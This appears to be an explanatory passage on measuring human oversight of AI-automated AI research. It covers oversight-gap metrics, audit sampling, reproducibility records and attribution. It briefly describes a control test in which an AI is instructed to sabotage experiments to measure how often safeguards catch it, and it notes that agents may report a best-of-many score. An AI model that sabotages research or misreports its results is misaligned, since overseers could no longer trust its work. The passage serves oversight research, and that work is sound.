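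According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), about 88% of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. This figure doesn't measure how many changes people checked, because a developer who tells an agent what to build has steered the change even if she never reads the code. Human involvement may also shrink. In November, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the company's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's progress.

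### Measuring and recording oversight

Chan and colleagues propose measuring the problem directly. They define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by freeing researchers to check, or widen it by producing more work and leaving fewer people who understand it. Of their 14 metrics, several would show which is happening:

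- **Time.** Software records how many hours researchers spend reviewing AI output.
- **Decisions.** Each time the company approves something like a large training run, staff record what AI contributed and who checked it.
- **Defects.** The company takes random samples of AI-generated code and analyses, and records which ones people reviewed, what was wrong, how serious it was and when somebody noticed.
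- **Detection.** In a controlled test, researchers instruct an AI to sabotage experiments and count how often the company's safeguards catch it.

The defect samples come closest to answering the question that reverts leave open, though Chan and colleagues also expect them to take the most effort. A count of defects is hard to interpret by itself. Three finds in 100 audits could mean that 5% of reports are defective and checkers find 60% of the defects, or that 15% are defective and checkers find only 20%. Planting errors would help distinguish these cases by showing what share checkers find. The sabotage test does this for deliberate attacks, but ordinary mistakes would need a separate test.

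People can audit an AI-run experiment only if it left a record. *Autonomous Research Agents* surveyed 24 research systems and found that the builders of 83% had released the code, but only 38% had released the seeds or detailed records needed to reproduce a run. The survey includes a checklist for reviewers that links each disclosure to the fault it would expose and sets the minimum evidence they should accept. For instance, a statement of how the agent selected its results helps a reader judge whether a reported score is the best of many attempts. Journals could require such records for publication, and laboratories could refuse to base decisions on reports that lack them.

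*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, a position paper at the ICML 2026 conference, calls for workflows that outsiders can observe by default, verification that keeps pace with agents' output, and clear attribution. It argues for attribution because peer review developed for human authors, whom others could question and punish. An agent has no reputation to lose, so there may be nobody to answer for a false result. A laboratory could start by having a named person sign every report behind a major decision and state whether they audited the files, read only the text, or relied on an automatic checker.
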